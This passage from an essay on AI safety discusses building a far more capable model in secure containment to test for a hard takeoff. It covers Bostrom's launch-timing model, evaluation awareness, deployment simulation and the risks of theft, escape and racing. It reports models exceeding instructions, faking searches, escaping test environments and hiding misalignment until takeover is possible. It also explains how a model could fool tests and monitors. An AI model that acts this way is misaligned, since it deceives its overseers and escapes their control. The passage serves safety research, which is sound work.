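Developers would first have to decide how much more capable the test model should be than the models in use. Researchers would learn little from a slightly stronger model that they wouldn't learn from the next release, and a model many generations ahead might be impossible to contain. In Cotra's example, effective compute grows 16-fold in a normal year, so a 16-fold jump would put the test model about a year ahead and a 256-fold jump about two years ahead. Companies already use much of their hardware for their largest training runs, so a big jump would probably require a longer run, chips taken from other work, or better algorithms.

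Researchers can scale up in stages, saving a checkpoint each time effective compute doubles. That gives them four checkpoints over a 16-fold increase and eight over a 256-fold one. They would give a copy of each checkpoint the same short course of reinforcement learning so that it could do real work. If this training differed between copies, they couldn't tell whether a change in behaviour came from the training or from greater capability. They would also have to write down a forecast before testing each copy, because it would be too easy to decide afterwards that any result was a jump, or that it was on trend all along.

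Testing is itself risky, because each test gives the model some way to affect people or computers. If researchers start by letting a model run programs and write long messages to staff, and it has suddenly become superhuman at hacking and manipulation, it might break out before anyone has looked at its scores.

The researchers would therefore start with tests that give the model almost no room to act. One option is a set of 100 hard multiple-choice questions, with software that blocks every output except A, B, C or D. All 100 answers carry at most 200 bits, about as much as 25 characters of text. If the score is close to the forecast, they go on to short written answers, then to programs that run on isolated computers, and finally to long simulated jobs. If the score is far above the forecast, they stop training until they understand why.

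This procedure requires little extra work, since companies already run most of these tests and would mainly have to change the order. It would not catch a model that gave wrong answers on purpose. It might also fail against a model so capable that even a very restricted test gave it a chance to cause harm.

The most important measurement is how much each checkpoint adds to AI research. Researchers could give copies of each checkpoint the same computing budget and problem, such as making a small model train more efficiently, and compare their results with those of human experts. The researchers could then use the improved method to train a new small model, let that model look for further improvements, and repeat. This would be a small version of the feedback loop, though it would miss any bottleneck that appears only at full scale.

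They would also measure how reliably the model performs each step of a break-in or a deception, and set up fake opportunities for it to copy its own weights or tamper with records. To test the safeguards, they could instruct one copy to sabotage its work and count how often the monitoring caught it. These tests need many trials, because a model that never misbehaves in 1,000 attempts could still have a true misbehaviour rate as high as about 0.3%. At a million tasks a day, that rate would produce about 3,000 incidents daily.

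| Measurement | Favours gradual growth | Favours hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to AI research | Rises about as fast as earlier checkpoints suggested | Leaps far above the forecast from one checkpoint to the next |
| Repeated rounds of self-improvement | Each round brings a smaller gain | Gains hold up or grow, and rounds are short |
| Dangerous behaviour | Appears first in mild or rare forms | Absent in many trials at one checkpoint and common at the next |
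| Safeguards | Catch a slowly falling share of sabotage | Work well at one checkpoint and fail at the next |

Researchers would learn more from a jump than from a smooth curve. If several measurements jumped at the same checkpoint, and scoring rules couldn't explain it, that would be strong evidence that a hard takeoff is possible. A smooth curve would be evidence for gradual growth only over the range tested. Yudkowsky could always reply that the threshold is a little higher, and the only way to answer him would be to train an even stronger model.

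### Bostrom's case for launching at a high risk

In a February 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) analyses a similar plan quantitatively, asking which launch date for superintelligence would most benefit people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure ageing and most diseases.

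His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Let m0 be a person's yearly risk of death today, and m1 the yearly risk after a successful launch. If the risk stays constant at m, the average person lives another 1/m years. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Without superintelligence, a person can expect q0/m0 quality-adjusted years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the person can expect (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is therefore better if

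(1 − x) × q1/m1 > q0/m0

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

Bostrom assumes that people today have an average of 40 years left to live, and that they would have 1,400 years if they survived a launch. The second figure is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. With equal quality of life, launching raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

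This result depends almost entirely on the huge number of extra years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The limit also falls a lot if people care less about the distant future. When each year counts about 3% less than the one before, the limit is about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years then count for almost nothing.

### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed fraction g each year. Writing r for −ln(1 − g), the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

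(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

Up to that point, waiting lowers the chance of dying in a failed launch by more than it raises the chance of dying of something else first. The table applies this rule to his figures, without discounting the future.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
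| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the model, the best wait before deployment is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. Very fast research soon makes the AI safe enough to deploy. If research is very slow, most people alive today will die before it helps, so the best choice is to deploy immediately, even with only a 50% chance of success.

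### The burst of safety progress

In the part of the paper most relevant to a secure test, Bostrom drops the assumption that safety research advances at a steady rate. He divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, AGI doesn't exist yet, and researchers work with weaker systems and theory. Phase 2 starts when developers have an AGI they could deploy, and lasts as long as they hold it back. He expects rapid progress at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can then examine the real system in a constrained environment, look for ways it fails while slowly raising its capabilities, and use its abilities to help with the work. He expects progress to slow once they have made the easy gains.

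In his examples, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of Phase 2, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. He also discounts the future by 3% a year and counts each additional year of life as worth slightly less than the one before.

Suppose AGI is available now, and safety progress in the five-year stage is 5% a year. If the risk is 1%, the best plan is to launch immediately. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. If AGI is ten years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is never longer than 1.3 years.

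If people can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best plan in the model is often to build it quickly and then study it before launch. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if AGI would normally take five years and the risk is now 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately, study it for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

The risk is still large after these short pauses. By his figures, a pause of 1.3 years cuts the risk by a little under half, so a risk of 50% falls to about 26%. Launching is then the better choice in the model, because further progress would be too slow to justify the deaths from other causes in the meantime.

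In these calculations, the AGI can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it, so keeping it in a laboratory carries no risk. Bostrom also considers a world in which near-AGI systems double the ordinary death rate during the pause, for instance by spreading biological weapons. For people alive today, that is equivalent to a 2.5% chance each year that the AGI escapes and kills everyone. If the risk at launch starts at 20%, the best pause shrinks from 1.3 years to about six and a half months. If it starts at 50%, the best pause is still 1.3 years. A moderate risk of escape would therefore weaken the case for a long study but not eliminate it.

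### What tests add

Bostrom also models tests that inform the decision to launch. Developers consider it equally likely that the initial risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They run a new test whenever safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk when tested has a 20% chance of failing.

These tests are crude, since a system with a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe usually passes. They are still informative when developers start with so little knowledge. Developers' initial estimate of the risk is 50%, the average of the seven values. If they could run one test at the beginning, a pass would lower that estimate to about 20%, and a fail would raise it to about 80%.

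With tests, the best launch date depends on the results, so the best plan is a rule for responding to them. In one of the eight scenarios, testing delays the average launch by almost two years and lowers the average risk from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it brings the launch forward by about two years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers don't wait as long to launch systems that keep passing. Overall expected benefit rises in every scenario, but by at most 3.6%. Bostrom says the gains are small partly because he assumes infrequent, insensitive tests. He also stresses that tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision, which is the fourth premise of the case for a secure test.

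### Objections to Bostrom's model

The mathematician Olle Häggström was dismayed by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to make philosophers take future generations seriously. The paper's model therefore gives no weight to the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

Counting future people makes the acceptable risk much lower. Suppose the only goal is for humanity to survive, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI wipes it out. If safety research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, then under the same rule, launch should wait until that risk falls below about 1%, compared with 19% in the table. Starting from a 50% risk, that takes about 38 years instead of 9.4. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that risks of a few percent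 could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people should accept higher risks.

Bostrom acknowledges this limitation. He leaves the analysis for future generations to later work and says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Häggström finds these caveats inadequate, because policymakers may take the conclusion seriously anyway and Bostrom chose which perspective to publish first.

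Häggström also argues that the model doesn't account for what living people want. He thinks few ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families. He suggests that the old would accept some delay for their grandchildren's sake and the young would accept some haste for their parents' sake, so the two roughly cancel out. But this covers only relatives who are already alive, and it leaves out any wish for humanity to continue.

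The surgery comparison is also weak because a patient decides for themselves whether to have an operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all. A defender could reply that people who die during a delay haven't consented to the delay either. That is a fair objection to an indefinite ban, but it doesn't give a company the right to decide alone.

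Someone can accept all these objections to an early launch and still support a secure test, because the test doesn't require a launch. The case for the test depends on Bostrom's claim that safety research speeds up sharply once the real system exists. He gives sensible reasons for this but no measurements. The claim also assumes that the system's behaviour in the laboratory is a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

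His results depend heavily on the assumed rates. The recommended pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years are exactly the times when he assumes safety progress slows. If the risk starts at 50% and progress in the five-year stage is 10% a year instead of 5%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 4.1. If progress is a steady 10% a year with no initial burst, the best pause is 8.4 years. The model is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for choosing a date. The size of the burst is probably the most important one to measure, and companies could start by recording how quickly they find and fix faults in each new AI model before they use it.

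Bostrom emphasises that a badly run pause can also do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or, if there is an exemption for national security, into military programmes. Regulation may produce paperwork without reducing the danger. A temporary pause may become permanent, or leave a compute overhang that makes later progress more abrupt.

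He thinks the least risky pause is for the leading developer to voluntarily give up some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he put the leader's advantage in early 2026 at only a few months. That might cover the 3.6-month pause in his example with the fastest safety progress, but a pause of 1.3 years would require competitors to agree or a government to intervene.

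## What a laboratory test can show about behaviour outside it

A secure test helps only if the model behaves in the laboratory much as it would outside. This is a fairly safe assumption for abilities. If a model breaks into a test server once, researchers know that it can break into servers of that kind. They don't yet know whether it would do so unasked during a routine job. METR (2026) assesses what AI agents are capable of separately from whether they would attempt anything harmful.

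Researchers can find the limits of a model's abilities by pushing it as hard as possible, with clear instructions, many attempts and extra training. This doesn't work for inclinations. If they tell a model to sabotage something and it does, they have mostly learned that it follows instructions. They need to see whether it misbehaves without being told to in the situations it will meet later, and there are far too many of those to test.

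Abilities are also hard to measure when a model is very capable. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks alone. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably about as capable as expected from the trend. That judgement is reasonable if capability grows gradually, but the trend would not hold in a hard takeoff.

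### The gap between before and after

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that however carefully people test, a gap will remain between the conditions in which they test their safety methods and those in which the methods have to work. People can test and repair the methods only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. Once an AI is strong enough that it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, the methods have to keep it from ever trying, and they have to work on the first attempt. The book compares this to launching a rocket. Engineers can run simulations and ground tests, but they can fix much less after liftoff.

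Yudkowsky argued against Christiano that a misaligned AI may hold back until it expects to succeed. Such an AI could behave perfectly in a laboratory test and disastrously outside it, even though its aims were the same in both.

Building a far more capable model in a secure setting doesn't fully solve this problem. The model may be capable enough to take over if it were free, but researchers observe it only where it has no real opportunity to do so. They can fake an opportunity, but then the result depends on whether the model believes the opportunity is real. Tighter containment makes the test safer but less like conditions outside the laboratory.

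Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, replies that the path from today's systems to such an AI is long and continuous. At present, a failure might mean that someone tricks a model into leaking private data. Later models may match a top human hacker, then a top hacking team, then the most capable states, and he expects a substantial gap between stages. A takeover would also require several abilities, which will probably arrive at different times, and an inclination to pursue hidden aims. He expects that inclination to change gradually between generations of models, so people should notice it well before AI is strong enough to kill everyone.

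In the book's main scenario, a model called Sable escapes its makers' control after a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak doesn't believe that a safety method will work one day and fail completely after a run like that. He doesn't claim that present methods are good enough, but if they aren't, he expects many failures of growing size before any that could cause extinction.

Barak's reply depends on models' abilities and inclinations both developing gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs a model that understands its position well enough to wait. It doesn't need a hard takeoff, since even if growth is smooth, some model will be the first that could take over. But a hard takeoff makes their argument much stronger, because the last model people studied might be far weaker than the first one that could take over.

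One of Barak's critics describes how smooth growth could still leave people without warning. Suppose misaligned models above some level of capability can reliably hide their aims, and a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Every model between the two levels will appear to behave well, whether or not it is misaligned. Researchers could study misaligned models only below the first level. Even there, a method that seemed to remove the misalignment might only have made the model slightly better at hiding it.

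Barak accepts that this kind of scheming is among the hardest things to study, but he thinks researchers can still learn about it from current models. His argument is most convincing for faults that a model has no reason to hide, such as carelessness or cheating on a task, and least convincing for a model that is deliberately waiting to misbehave.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It doesn't require much skill, because many tests look nothing like real work. They may contain exam-style questions or an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave.

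A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then behaves differently. Researchers look for signs of recognition in the reasoning the model writes before it acts, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic mainly discussed cases in which the model had not said it was in an evaluation, but cautioned that this alone was far from enough.

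Good test results are harder to interpret when a model may have known it was being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models improved because they were better trained or because they knew they were being evaluated. Either would improve test results, but only better training would make the models safer in use.

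Training can make the problem worse. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes their tests, they may have removed the fault, or they may have taught the model what to do in tests. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell which of these explains the alignment scores companies report, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control.

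### How much a clean result proves

Even if a model never recognises a test, thousands of trials can miss rare failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.001. After 3,000 trials without a failure, researchers can therefore be 95% confident only that the model fails less than about once in 1,000 uses, which still allows up to about a million failures in a billion uses.

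If a model completes a series of trials without failing, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. To show with that confidence that a model fails no more than once in a billion uses, researchers would need about three billion trials without a failure. The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use, and they aren't if the model can tell that it is being tested.

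Passing a test is stronger evidence that a model is safe when dangerous models rarely pass. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so a model picked at random has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that safe models always pass. If dangerous models pass 70% of the time, 140 of them will pass along with the 800 safe ones. A model that has passed then has a 140 in 940 chance of being dangerous, or about 15%. If dangerous models pass only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 20 in 820, or about 2%.

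So a clean result is stronger evidence of safety the more often the test catches dangerous models. Running more tests may not help. Suppose a model has to pass ten tests, and dangerous models pass each one 70% of the time. If the results are independent, only about 3% of dangerous models pass all ten, and a clean record lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 0.7%. But if 70% of dangerous models recognise every test and pass, while the other 30% recognise none and always fail, the chance after ten clean tests is 15%, the same as after one.

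### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Companies can't run billions of trials before each release, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from smaller tests. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, published in 2025, uses the fact that some queries are much more likely than others to make a model misbehave. Anthropic estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful response, in some cases by sampling many responses and counting the harmful ones. This can reveal a risk that would almost certainly not show up in a single response.

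Anthropic then looked at how the risk of the worst query changed as it tested more queries. The logarithm of that risk followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplied the logarithm by the same factor. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful response once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so about once in 32,000. The risk has risen from 10^−6 to 10^−4.5, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will produce a harmful response about once in 2,400 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 340.

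In tests of whether models would provide dangerous information, Anthropic extrapolated over large ranges, such as from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Anthropic also forecast how likely a model was to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, on the worst of a set of multiple-choice questions. The average error in the predicted probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method.

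These are good results for a hard problem, but they concern fairly tame behaviour. In one question, a model with an ordinary office role could show a preference for power by choosing to create new policies rather than analyse existing ones, which is much milder than a real attempt to seize power. The method also extrapolates from a few queries to many for the same model, and doesn't predict what a stronger model will do. If a model is waiting for a real opportunity and none of the test queries offers one, there may be no pattern to extrapolate.

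### Simulating a release

OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to make the tests more realistic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counted the known kinds. After release, the researchers graded real conversations the same way to see how accurate their forecasts had been.

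The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. In 13 cases, a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common and the researchers could compare the simulation with OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that have made earlier models misbehave. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the older method did so in 7.

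The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. However, for GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate overall than assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The simulation did better mainly on behaviours whose rates had changed substantially, where it gave the better forecast in 8 of 11 cases. These cases matter most for safety, because a forecast is less useful when a rate stays the same.

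Williams and colleagues made their biggest error in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it has searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Their audit would also have found calculator hacking before it first appeared in GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but it is a single example of a fairly common fault.

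The simulation did especially well on evaluation awareness. The researchers measured this in GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real or a test. They also checked whether GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test or discussed how people were overseeing it.

| Setting | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning discusses oversight |
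|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

A model that behaved well only when it thought it was being tested would behave well in nearly every scheming test but in only about one real conversation in twenty. A company that relied on the scheming tests would learn almost nothing about how such a model behaves in real conversations. The simulation would be much more informative, at least for models no more perceptive than GPT-5.2. A far more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

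Simulation is harder when a model works with tools, because its actions can change files, websites and other systems. If researchers let an unreleased model act on live systems, the test could cause the harm it is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' results. They tried this on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only versions of network services, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. Without that access, the judge did so 11.6% of the time.

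Williams and colleagues acknowledge three limits of their simulations. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Their graders often depend on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and future models may reason less openly. People may also use a new model differently from the old one.

That last limit matters most in a hard takeoff. Simulated deployment works best under gradual growth, when a secure test is least necessary, because past conversations are a good guide when the next model will do roughly the same jobs. In a hard takeoff, people would soon trust a far more capable model with work that nobody would have given its predecessor, and the old conversations would contain no examples of that work. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden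 changes in what models can do.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines this kind of evidence to assess the chance that the company's models will cause a catastrophe. The company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low in August, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway.

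Anthropic thinks hidden misalignment is unlikely partly because of its experience with earlier models. This reasoning applies Barak's argument and depends on each model resembling the last. Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left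 out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

For a secure test, METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the fact that it agreed. The main reason for thinking today's models are safe is that their capabilities are limited. That reason would no longer apply, because the test is meant to build a model with much less limited capabilities. The researchers would have to rely on safeguards and alignment evidence that METR found unconvincing even for weaker models.

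### Making clean results more informative

An alarming result can be stronger evidence than a clean one. In the example with 1,000 models, safe models always passed, so any model that failed had to be dangerous. Real tests sometimes produce false alarms. If 5% of safe models also failed, and dangerous ones still passed 70% of the time, 60 dangerous and 40 safe models would fail. A failure would then raise the probability that a model was dangerous from 20% to 60%, while a pass would lower it only to about 16%.

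It also takes far fewer trials to show that a model fails often than to show that it rarely fails. The 9 bad runs out of 43 at the UK institute suggest that the failure rate under those conditions was roughly between 11% and 35%. If none of the 43 runs had been bad, the true rate could still have been nearly 7%.

Anthropic suggests judging what an alarming test result means for real use by asking whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in deployment, and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. A model that does something terrible in an absurd scenario may be less worrying than one that bends the rules during ordinary office work.

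The best way to make a clean result more informative is to find out how often the test misses a dangerous model. Researchers can deliberately train models with hidden faults and ask testers who don't know which models are faulty to find them. Suppose the testers catch 18 out of 20. The true catch rate is probably between 68% and 99%. At the low end, a clean result would reduce a 20% chance of danger to about 7%, and at the high end to well under 1%. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so these estimates may be somewhat optimistic.

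The same check is useful for searches through past records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search of about 141,000 test records missed an incident because it overlooked a set of records in which the model had internet access. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million records and found the known incidents again, but no others as serious. The second result is much more convincing than the first, partly because the search found the incidents already known.

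It also helps to combine methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A model that recognises staged opportunities might still be caught by a realistic simulation or by an examination of its internal activity. Companies could publish their forecasts before release and let outsiders compare them with what happens, which would show over time how far to trust their clean results. In a secure test, they would need to remeasure the catch rate at each checkpoint.

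## The objection that the test brings the danger closer

A secure test could give accurate results and still do more harm than good, because a company has to build the dangerous model before studying it. Building the model could spread new methods, speed up AI research, give thieves something to steal, alarm rivals and create a product the company badly wants to use.

### Methods that leak

A secure test may depend on better algorithms as well as more chips. Algorithms are easier for rivals to copy than a building full of chips, because an employee who changes jobs can remember how they work. Rivals may not even need the details, since knowing that an approach works lets them focus their own research on it.

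In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former research head Bob McGrew recalls that OpenAI had worked on reasoning models for years, and that Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic then took them up within a few months. He adds that a new technique often comes with an overhang of compute, data and easy improvements, so those who adopt it can advance very fast at first.

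Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer paused, a group with a tenth of its compute could match the leader's models in a little over two years. If a method leaked from the secure test and made training four times as efficient, the same group could match the models the leader had before the test in about eleven months.

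The risk depends on what makes the test model stronger. If the company just used more chips, rivals learn little that they can afford to copy. If it found a better method, it can protect the method only by telling fewer people, which conflicts with the purpose of the test, because governments and other companies have to learn enough to believe a warning. Carlsmith sees a similar problem with international safety reviews, because the United States would expect anything it showed a rival country's inspectors to leak at once.

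### A model that helps to build the next one

The danger can also grow without a leak. If a company uses the test model for AI research while keeping it from customers, the feedback loop starts inside the secure setting.

Companies already use unreleased models in this way. In August 2026 Anthropic described a model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company used it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. Data generation is a particular concern because a model that writes training material for its successors could pass its faults on to them.

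Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August, and that agents had taken over much of the work of solving researchers' technical problems. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A far more capable model would probably need fewer interventions, which would make it more useful for research and harder to supervise.

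In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They warn that safeguards for the first step are unreliable and that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages at full scale without risking disaster.

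This is awkward for a secure test, whose most important measurement is how much each checkpoint adds to AI research. To measure that, researchers have to let the model do AI research, and they can't undo its discoveries. They could give it problems that the company's own staff have already solved in private. A good answer would then show the model's ability but advance the field little. But this won't work for repeated rounds of self-improvement, because each round has to build on something new.

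Research use is probably the most serious of these dangers, because the company benefits immediately and outsiders can't see it happening. A company could prevent most of this use by running the model only for the tests, but it would then have to leave its best research tool unused while its competitors kept working.

### Theft and escape

A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, and nobody can recall the copy. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so the thief avoids the most expensive part. Hendrycks and colleagues think spies need only an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone to watch the AI projects at most companies. Stealing the weights should be harder than that, but spies would put more effort into getting a model years ahead of the public ones.

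An escape is different because the model itself looks for a way out. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have reported models getting out of their test environments. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. He also says OpenAI can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down. A secure test would therefore need better monitoring just as one of the main monitoring methods is becoming less reliable.

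The risk of theft or escape grows with the length of the test. If the chance were 1% a month, it would be about 11% over a year and 21% over two. Nobody knows the actual monthly chance, but a few weeks of tests on each checkpoint would be safer than keeping the model for years. Deleting the weights afterwards would end the risk, but few companies would willingly delete the best model in the world.

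### Rivals who speed up or strike

To outsiders, a secure test looks much like an attempt to get ahead, because both involve an enormous training run, strict secrecy and a model far beyond any in use. A competitor that hears about the test may hurry to train its own model and spend less time on safety.

The leading companies are close enough for this to be a real concern. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model when Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026 because of hacking risks. A company might therefore have little time before a competitor catches up, though the timing doesn't show that Anthropic's work made OpenAI hurry.

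Governments might try to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how attacks could escalate from spying to stealing weights and secretly sabotaging training runs, then to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Putting the data centre deep underground would offer limited protection, because construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

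They think the threat of sabotage is mostly useful, because it would discourage any state from racing for dominance. Carlsmith thinks a regime based on this threat looks dangerously unstable, partly because it would stop working if countries learned to defend their projects. Secret sabotage would also make the results of a secure test less trustworthy. Researchers might spend months studying a fault that a foreign agency had planted, or rely on monitoring that the agency had disabled.

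A competitor speeding up seems much more likely than an attack, at least while a single company runs the test. An attack would be easier to imagine if a government ran it, or the model seemed likely to give one country a decisive military advantage. Inspections could reassure rivals, but they would have to show that the project was safe without revealing how to copy it.

### The pressure to use it

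A company gives up very little when it promises, before training, not to deploy a dangerous model, but once the model exists, the company loses revenue every month it holds the model back. In early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to reassure Wall Street and governments at the same time. OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, even though the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities at first.

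Employees with direct knowledge of unreleased models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Less selfish motives would also weigh against safety. If the model could design new medicines, people would reasonably ask how many patients would die while researchers studied it.

People can also disagree about how to respond to a warning. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August 2026, while Anthropic said its own most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed its planned safeguards. Both decisions may have been right for the models concerned, but a company that is free to interpret a warning after it arrives can usually find a reason to continue.

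### What happened in virology

Virologists have argued since 2011 about whether to create a danger in order to study it. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and most of it is harmless. The dispute is about experiments that could make a dangerous virus spread more easily.

Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* describes the two experiments that started the controversy over this research. Both used H5N1, a bird flu that had infected only about 600 people by early 2013 but, by the usual estimates, had killed more than half of them. In Wisconsin, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu. In the Netherlands, Ron Fouchier passed a modified H5N1 virus from ferret to ferret, letting it adapt to each new animal. Both produced viruses that spread between ferrets through the air, and Fouchier's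 needed as few as five additional mutations. In 2011 he said his team had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

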